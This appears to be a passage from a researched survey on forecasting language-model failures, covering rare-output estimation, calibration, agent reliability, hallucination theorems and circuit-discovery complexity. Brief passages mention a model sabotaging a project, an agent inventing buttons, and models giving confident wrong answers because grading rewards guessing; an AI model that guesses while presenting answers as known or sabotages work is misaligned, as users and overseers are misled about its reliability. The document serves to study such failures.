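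Mathematicians have turned the problems into templates, so the organizers can make as many versions as they need. In one template, the task is to find a length in a triangle whose three sides are left blank, and a short program calculates the answer for any permitted values. The collection contains 180 problems, half of them not previously online, and the organizers keep 30 for the final test. Testing at least eight models on these gives about 240 test cases. With that many cases, a program that guessed could score 56% by luck, so small differences between entrants' scores will mean little.

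The organizers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58.37% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier that used signs of uncertainty in the model's chain of thought was right 69.23% of the time (±10.13 points), compared with 50% for guessing. With margins this wide, the difference between the methods is uncertain, and the probe may be hardly better than chance. Neither method identifies how the model solved the problem.

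The proposal contains no results from entrants. A high score will not necessarily mean that an entrant has understood a mechanism, since entrants may use evidence from a model's behavior as well as from its activations. The organizers also plan to leave out borderline cases that users would have to deal with, in which the model solves the original problem only some of the time or the changes have no consistent effect.

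### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Some failures are so rare that testing is unlikely to reveal them. If a model produces a dangerous output on one prompt in ten million, a test with 100,000 random prompts will miss it 99% of the time, but a service that handles a billion prompts will produce about a hundred such outputs on average.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that studies this problem, tries to estimate such probabilities without waiting for the output to occur. Two of its researchers, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined a simple version:

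p = probability that the model's top-scoring token is t, for an input drawn at random from D

Here t is the unwanted token, and D specifies exactly how often each input occurs. They used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish tokens. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

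Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the unwanted output more common and then corrects for the change:

estimate = average over the sampled inputs x of [ p(x) / q(x) ] × [ 1 if the output is t, otherwise 0 ]

In this formula, p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution. Suppose the inputs that produce t have a combined probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes each of them 10,000 times more common. About 1% of the sampled inputs will then produce t. Each counts for 1/10,000, so the estimate is 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million.

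The two other methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The better one records the activations just before the final scores and splits each input's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce t.

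Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the better extrapolation method also clearly beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that cause the output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that leads to a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

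These estimates were easier to make than they would be in practice. The input tokens were drawn independently, so most inputs were nonsense, and the unwanted output was a single token that an ordinary filter could have blocked. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those probabilities, since finding them is the purpose of the estimate.

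Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. It starts with many sets of activations, discards those furthest from producing the output, makes varied copies of the rest and repeats. It can then estimate a probability of one in a million as six successive steps of one in ten. On the same kind of small model, their method generally did better than the older extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe may prefer an estimate that is too high, but one who has to investigate every alarm may not.

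### Reading an average from the weights

All these methods still run the model on sample inputs. ARC's longer-term aim is to estimate a model's behavior from its weights alone, and a single neuron shows how this can work. Suppose the neuron computes 3x + 4y and turns negative results into zero, and that x and y independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25. The neuron's average output is therefore

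√25 / √(2π) ≈ 2.0

which nobody needed to measure by trying values of x and y. In a network, the next layer receives numbers that no longer follow exact bell curves. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track the means, the variances and a series of further corrections from layer to layer. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are networks that have layers of neurons but no attention.

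For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was in some cases as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much arithmetic as N sampling runs, it sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%, where sampling would almost always have given zero. The team also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficient precision, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof assumes that the neurons apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used the more common function that turns negative numbers into zero.

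These tests used untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates structure that can make particular higher-order corrections much more important. The method would need additional guidance on which corrections to track. In its announcement of a contest on such methods, ARC describes the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

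A researcher at ARC outlines how the group hopes to forecast how often a powerful model will fail catastrophically. Developers would monitor training, record structure as it forms in the weights, use that record to improve their estimate of the failure rate, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They would need to monitor training because studying the finished network might not work. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If the same were true of a network's weights, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

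Much of this plan is still undeveloped. The researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of using structure in this way, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The group has also done little concrete work on real inputs. A model's weights don't show how often people will ask it for homework help, so that information has to come from data. The plan also requires a mathematical definition of the behavior to encourage, which is harder to write for a sabotaged project than for a single unwanted token.

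### The distance to a forecast for a frontier model

To forecast a frontier model's failures in general, researchers would have to say which kinds of input lead to failure, what the failure will be and how often it will happen. No method described here provides all three. Huang and colleagues can flag individual answers, but only on a task whose procedure researchers already know. Gurnee and colleagues predicted one specific failure after studying one narrow skill in detail. Wu and Hilton can estimate how often an output occurs, but only if someone names the output and describes the inputs exactly.

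The models are also far from the frontier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small by current standards, the parentheses networks had at most three layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is several generations old. Task length may be a harder problem than model size, because today's agents can work for hours and take thousands of steps, each of which changes the inputs to the next. Predicting one token or one multiple-choice answer is much easier than predicting that an agent will misread a file early on and delete the wrong data later. After a single step, the paired runs of the web agent that invented buttons had already diverged too far to compare.

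Forecasts for a narrow task are more realistic. A company that uses a model to check invoices could identify the steps behind the model's correct answers, then flag new invoices on which those steps don't appear. It would have to repeat the work each time it changed the model, because different activations can represent the same step in the new one. It would also need to show that the flags catch errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. On the exam questions, the only task in the table whose mechanism was mostly unknown, confidence did about as well without any knowledge of the mechanism.

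## Predicting failures from the task and from past behaviour

A model's confidence, the kind of training it had, the difficulty of the question and its record on earlier questions can all help predict its errors, even when nobody has examined its internal workings. Such predictions take much less work than tracing a mechanism, and they are often possible for commercial models whose weights are secret.

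### What next-word prediction makes difficult

In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues derived likely failures of language models from what training rewards, which is mostly predicting the next word in internet text. They compare the effects to human back pain, which our descent from animals that walked on four legs helps explain. Language models now do many jobs other than predicting text, but their behaviour might still show traces of the original job.

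The argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, a text predictor favors the output with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is the probability of the output as a piece of text, regardless of the input. In some tasks, such as decoding a shift cipher, it shouldn't matter. The cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so each coded message has only one correct decoding. The first factor is 1 for that decoding and 0 for any other. But a network only estimates the first factor, and its estimates for wrong decodings are rarely exactly zero.

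In one test, the correct decoding described names that "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model's estimate of the first factor was 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", and "changed" is 100 times more likely in such a sentence. Multiplying the two factors gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so the model favors "changed". If more practice with the cipher had lowered the estimate for "changed" to 0.001, the ratio would be 0.9 to 0.1, and the model would probably have written "chanted".

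McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted fewer errors when the correct output is a probable piece of text. They also predicted fewer errors when the task is common in the training data, because more examples improve the model's estimates. They expected the probability of the input to matter less, since networks usually handle new inputs of a familiar kind.

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher people use online to hide puzzle hints. It decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Another test covered every possible shift. The same method can undo all of them, but GPT-4 got at least half the messages right only for shifts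 of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones in a large collection of web text. For each of the other shifts, it got fewer than 3% right.

The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks, as expected. The exception was giving a public figure's birthday, which a model can't work out and must have memorized.

The argument predicts which of two kinds of input will cause more errors, but not how many errors either will cause. McCoy and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected models to make mistakes, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to ordinary use.

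### Newer models on tasks with one right answer

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it returned on harder tests. For example, o1 sorted words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but it did substantially worse on the reverse order when every word on the list began with "i".

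Sometimes the difference appeared only in the amount of reasoning. o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. A rule about which tasks are difficult for a model can therefore remain true but stop predicting failures, because the model compensates with more reasoning.

Models have improved a lot since then, and an agent that can run code needs only a few lines to decode a shift cipher. Models can still make errors on exact tasks when they have to work out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), models had to predict the exact output of real programs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than OpenAI's GPT-6 models, was right 74.8% of the time with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning off. With high reasoning, it got 93.0%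 of short outputs right but only 77.0% of long ones, and about 65% on questions about a program's state partway through. These results don't test the argument about likely text, but they give users a reason to expect more errors on long outputs and intermediate states.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, look for a similar limit with an even simpler task. They ask a model to count copies of one repeated symbol and measure how long the sequence can be before exact counting stops being reliable.

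A direct test of the Bayesian argument would measure a model's preference among outputs separately from the evidence in the input. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes such a test, which asks small open models what shift produced a string of random letters. Every shift fits a random string equally well, so any stable preference must come from the model. If a model preferred a shift of 13, a user could predict which wrong shift it would tend to pick for a difficult message.

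### Rating the question and the model

None of these rules gives the chance that a model will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) estimate this chance in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by rating questions and models on the same 18 scales. These include logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. Each question gets a level from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, and a separate rating for how hard its answer is to guess.

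GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of them, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher and fitted an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp( k × (demand − ability) ))

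Here k sets how steeply the curve falls. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is 50%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. A typical problem from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, demands level 2. If k is 1.5 (an invented value), the formula gives a 98% chance of success at level 2 and a 32% chance at level 5. The hard problems in OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, demand levels of about 4 or 5 on several scales at once. The model's measured accuracy was 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard OlymMATH problems.

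The ratings also explain why the same model scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%), a set of science questions, than on the easy OlymMATH problems (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning but much more scientific knowledge.

To combine the scales, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each model's past results. The forest uses a new question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of success. Its average AUC-ROC was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone would give 0.5, because every question would get the same chance of success. In the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text did just as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.69 on new benchmarks.

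For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the random forest's AUC-ROC dropped from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is a shortage of questions hard enough that such models fail them. Today's best models are much stronger than o1, so this method would need harder questions to predict their failures. The scales also cover only abilities, while many failures come from tendencies, such as agreeing with the user. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by a secondary author of the paper, discusses extending the scales to such "propensities".

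### Whether 90% means 90%

The AUC-ROC depends only on how the scores rank, so halving them all would not change it. A user deciding which answers to check also needs to know how often answers with a score of 90% are right. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level. The confidence can be the probability the network assigned to its output, or the model's reply when asked how sure it is.

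The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table shows 1,000 invented answers in five bins.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 30% | 100 | 35 | 35% | 5 |
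| 50% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 |

The calibration error is 0.05 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.50 × 10 = 8 points. The last bin contributes 5 of these points because it contains half of the model's answers and the model is overconfident there by 10 points.

Good calibration alone doesn't help users find errors. The model in the table is right 64% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 64%, its calibration error would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. The scores in the table are more useful, with an AUC-ROC of 0.71 if ties count as half.

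Calibration can fail without warning when the inputs change. Suppose a hospital starts to treat a different group of patients, and the model's accuracy in the last bin falls from 80% to 60% while its confidence stays the same. The calibration error rises from 8 points to 18, but the hospital would notice only by checking some of the new answers.

Confidence can also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as Huang and colleagues found when they changed the currency format in questions about prices. Zhou and colleagues trained separate predictors instead of using the models' own confidence, and these lost some of their calibration on unfamiliar questions. The size of the loss depended on the predictor. Calibration error rose from 1 point on familiar tasks to 4 on new benchmarks for the random forest, and from 4 to 12 for the fine-tuned language model.

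### Agents that succeed only some of the time

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

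Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models. Confidence scores had generally become better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent's confidence can therefore match its overall success rate but still poorly predict which tasks it will fail.

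The team also ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it. They measured consistency as

consistency on one task = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. This limits what anyone can predict from the task alone. If an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs on a task, the best single prediction is that it will succeed, and this will be wrong 40% of the time.

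Most agents coped well when tools timed out or returned errors, but many were more sensitive to the wording of the instructions. Even replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan" could affect their performance.

Over 24 months of model releases, the agents' overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Errors in a benchmark can also distort the measurements. Before the team removed 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, the agents looked less well calibrated because the answer key marked some confident correct answers as wrong.

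### Where people expect models to fail

People often judge a model as they would judge a person. Someone who saw GPT-4 decode a message whose letters had been shifted by 13 places would reasonably have expected it to decode one shifted by 12, but GPT-4 failed at that more than 97% of the time.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who had seen a model get something right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. They collected 19,000 examples of these judgments across 79 tasks. The judgments followed consistent patterns, which a program could learn to predict, but the models' successes did not always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

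In an invented example, a weak model would get 50 of 100 questions right, but users trust it with only 40, and it gets 38 of those right. A stronger model would get 80 right, so users trust it with 90, and it gets 74 of those right. The stronger model is better overall, but its users act on 16 wrong answers instead of 2.

Errors on easy questions make this problem worse. The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues cites earlier research in which models solved very difficult college-level mathematics problems but struggled with some basic arithmetic. Users of such models can't safely check only the answers to hard questions. Newer models probably make fewer simple mistakes, but users who rarely see one may stop looking for them.

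### What can be learned without opening the model

Once someone has rated the questions and run a model on them, training the random forest takes about four seconds on an ordinary processor. The fine-tuned predictor took 300 hours on a graphics chip. Developers can run the same questions on a new model, but researchers who rely on a mechanism have to find it again in the new network. Ratings can also be used to predict failures on tasks whose mechanism nobody knows. When the mechanism is known, as with the price questions, internal evidence can still be worth the extra work.

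Ability ratings only partly explain a failure. If a model with a quantitative ability of 4.5 fails on a problem that demands level 5, its profile shows the kind of difficulty involved, which helps a user choose a better model. But the rating summarises how often the model failed on earlier problems, so it doesn't show which step went wrong. The argument from training explains why a model would have a particular weakness, but not what happened inside the network on a given run.

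Garnelo and Czarnecki show that we can know where a model fails without knowing why. Claude Opus 4.6 often does badly at classifying the rows of a table without tools, and they tested five possible reasons. Separating the classes, rounding the numbers and asking for fewer predictions at a time hardly helped. The layout of the table wasn't the problem either, since the model could copy an answer placed in one of 60 columns.

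Garnelo and Czarnecki rewrote 31 datasets to have different numbers of columns, making each new column a random mixture of the original ones. Claude's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while none of the eight standard methods they compared it with got worse. With 16 or more columns, Claude usually did no better than always guessing the most common class. A user can act on this pattern without knowing why it occurs, by giving wide tables to an ordinary statistical program.

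Researchers can also use rules like this to decide where to look for a mechanism. They could give an open model the same data in two columns and in 16, and compare its activations. For the cipher errors, they could check whether "chanted" appears in the activations before the model writes "changed". If it does, the model decoded the message correctly and then replaced the word with a more likely one. If it doesn't, the decoding probably failed.

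## Whether some unreliability can never be removed

Difficulty ratings and past results give only a probability that a model will answer correctly. Some people believe that no method will turn all these probabilities into certainties, because part of a model's unreliability is irreducible. "Irreducible" can mean that the error rate can't reach zero, that nobody can tell beforehand which outputs will be wrong, or that nobody can explain an error even after seeing it.

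With a fair die, the first two claims are true and the third is false. Anyone who guesses the number before each throw will be wrong five times in six on average, and can't know which guesses will fail. But a slow-motion film of a throw could show why the die landed as it did.

A chaotic system is different again. Imagine a device that starts with a number x between 0 and 1, applies the rule

new x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

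Some failures can be prevented even though they can't be predicted individually. Suppose a device takes a starting value, repeats a calculation 50 times, and fails if the result is above 0.9. A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so someone who knows that value to one part in a billion loses track after about 30 steps and can't forecast whether the device will fail. The failure rate is easy to forecast, since about 20% of starting values lead to a failure. An engineer with a log of all 50 steps can explain any failure afterwards, and can prevent all of them by adding a part that limits the result to 0.9. An eight-digit calculator that has to give the exact value of 1/3 is the opposite case, since its error is completely predictable but unavoidable.

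### Facts that appear only once

The best-known mathematical results about unavoidable errors in language models concern the error rate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some models must hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, even if their training text contains no mistakes. Their theorem covers base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants.

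The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from a rule. One example in the paper is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model that never read about this lunch can't work out what she ate. By contrast, a model can learn that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen those two numbers together.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such facts the training text leaves out. The share of observations in a sample that are of things appearing only once is roughly the share of further observations that will be of things not in the sample at all. If 20% of the birthdays in a training set belong to people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of the birthdays in new text from the same source will belong to people whose birthday isn't in the training set. A base model that imitates this source will state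 birthdays for such people about as often, but it has to guess the dates, and on average 364 of every 365 guesses will be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2 / w − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain the training data's only answer to their question, and w is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The model gives some answers a probability above 1/w, and δ is the difference between how often those answers appear in the training data and how often the model produces them.

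For birthdays, w is 364. With 100 million training examples and s at 20%, the error rate is at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% if the model is perfectly calibrated. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this example, so the theorem can't be made much stronger.

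The result depends on the facts being arbitrary and on δ being small. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Many familiar errors fall outside the result because they don't involve arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to publications, since most publications appear in many places. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people, but the theorem doesn't make that mistake unavoidable.

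A better model can remove other errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

The exact percentages should also be treated with caution. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and miscalibration. The strength of this relationship varied so much between types of model and data that the paper drew only qualitative conclusions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the original bound becomes uninformative when the training set is large compared with the number of unseen statements.

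Where the theorem applies, it makes errors easier to predict. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training data and the model gives a date anyway, the date is almost certainly wrong. Nobody can predict which wrong date the model will give, but a user deciding whether to trust the answer doesn't need to know that.

### A model that may decline to answer

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which makes it badly calibrated in the sense of δ.

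Training after the base stage can make a model more likely to decline when it doesn't know the answer, and the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it does. But models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

They blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right improves the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

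p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of −1, and one with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5.

A model that can't reliably identify which questions it can answer will also decline some that it could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measured this on 50 questions with older models. Instructing GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain reduced hallucinations to zero, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

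The error rate can reach zero if the system is allowed to decline questions. The statistical argument limits how many questions it can answer without errors, and a hospital would need doctors to answer the rest.

### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a result about all language models, whatever their design or training data. Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small example has three models and three yes/no questions:

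| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model B | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model C | No | No | **No** |
| Truth | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers in bold, so each model is wrong at least once. Xu and colleagues do the same with an endless list of questions and an endless list that contains every model of a given kind at every stage of its training. They also construct a second set of correct answers. On each question, it differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

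The proof is sound and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. But it defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models, and gives no reason to think that people's actual questions have such answers. It also allows each question exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. This definition rules out the reply that works against the statistical argument, that a model can avoid hallucinating by saying it doesn't know.

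A model can be wrong infinitely often and still be wrong very rarely. There are infinitely many square numbers, but only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are squares. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but the proof doesn't show that. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that the errors can be rare enough not to matter. It points out that computers are very useful even though there are infinitely many functions they can't compute.

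Real models also accept only prompts up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and a table could in principle hold the right answer to each. Nobody could build a table that large, but that is a practical obstacle, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many errors it causes.

### Computations without a shortcut

A system that makes few errors might still be impossible to predict by any method quicker than running it. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a shortcut, since the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total, 500,500, without the separate additions. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), he argues that trained networks use such processes, so people can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of how they work.

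Wolfram's evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. In one, each cell of a grid takes its color from nearby cells in the row above, using one of two simple rules. Training changes the rule in one random cell at a time and keeps any change that doesn't make the result worse. Wolfram trained grids to make a pattern survive for exactly 50 steps. This usually succeeded, but most of the solutions had no recognizable design. A person could have solved the problem by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen cell, but training normally didn't find that solution.

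This is good evidence that training can produce a complicated solution where a simple one exists. It's weaker evidence of irreducibility, because a process can look complicated and still have a shortcut. The binary digits of π look random, but a formula discovered in 1995 gives any one of them without calculating the earlier ones. Wolfram doesn't prove that his grids have no shortcut. His grids also learn by random changes, while large language models learn by a different method. Researchers have found recognizable procedures in parts of these models, such as one that links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin.

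Wolfram expects exceptions too. He writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility". For example, nobody can follow all the molecules in a gas, but simple laws describe the gas as a whole. He doubts only that the pockets in neural networks will match what people want to know. As with the gas, the chaotic device's overall failure rate was easy to calculate, although its individual failures were hard to predict. ARC's hope of estimating how often a model fails without predicting each failure depends on this difference.

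Irreducibility also doesn't prevent anyone from running the model. A hospital that has a patient's record can put it through a copy of the model and see the output before anyone relies on it, although random sampling and server traffic can make the output vary between runs. The hospital can't tell from this whether the output is wrong. If Wolfram is right, it also can't replace the model with a short rule that covers all future patients. An engineer could still trace every step that led to an error, but the trace would be as long as the computation.

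### The cost of finding a small circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit that explains an output, finding it may take too long. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten neurons, too many to test. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether cleverer methods could avoid such a search. It covers multilayer perceptrons, which lack attention, and analyzes many questions that researchers ask about circuits. The table lists five of these questions.

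| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At most k neurons that reproduce the output on one input | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons that reproduce the output on every input | Harder class (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| At most k neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Any circuit that reproduces the output on one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Efficient method exists |
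| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Efficient method exists |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Checking a proposed circuit on one input is easy because it takes only one run, but checking it on every input is harder because a researcher would have to rule out any exception. The harder check also matters more for predicting failures, since a circuit that matches the network on familiar inputs may not match it on new ones.

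These problems have no efficient general method if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. If P equaled NP, all five problems in the table would have efficient methods.

The results also apply only to the worst case. They rule out a method that works quickly on every network, but trained networks might be easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. Keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither do the kinds of approximation they studied. However, the NP-complete problems can be translated into a standard logic problem that programs often solve well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network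 models".

The fourth problem in the table shows how researchers can settle for a weaker result. They can remove neurons one after another until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining neurons reproduce the output, and removing the restored neuron from them would change it. Many of the others may contribute nothing, so the set could be a poor explanation for a person to read, but it would be enough for someone who needs a place to intervene.

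Other researchers look for guarantees that cover only part of the problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuits found by one common method change markedly when the prompts are reworded, and other researchers have used verification to certify that a given circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. Such a certificate would help with small changes such as a misspelling, but not with a new kind of question.

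### Errors that differ from one run to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is inconsistent. They ran models many times on the same tasks and used a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much single answers differ from that average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs, and a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.7, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the total error is 0.30. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance the error-incoherence, which here is 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%. A model that chose the same wrong answer every time would have an error-incoherence of zero.

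They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs of each. Variance accounted for a larger share of the error when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because when the team split the runs on each question or programming task into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was substantially more incoherent even though the two were about equally accurate.

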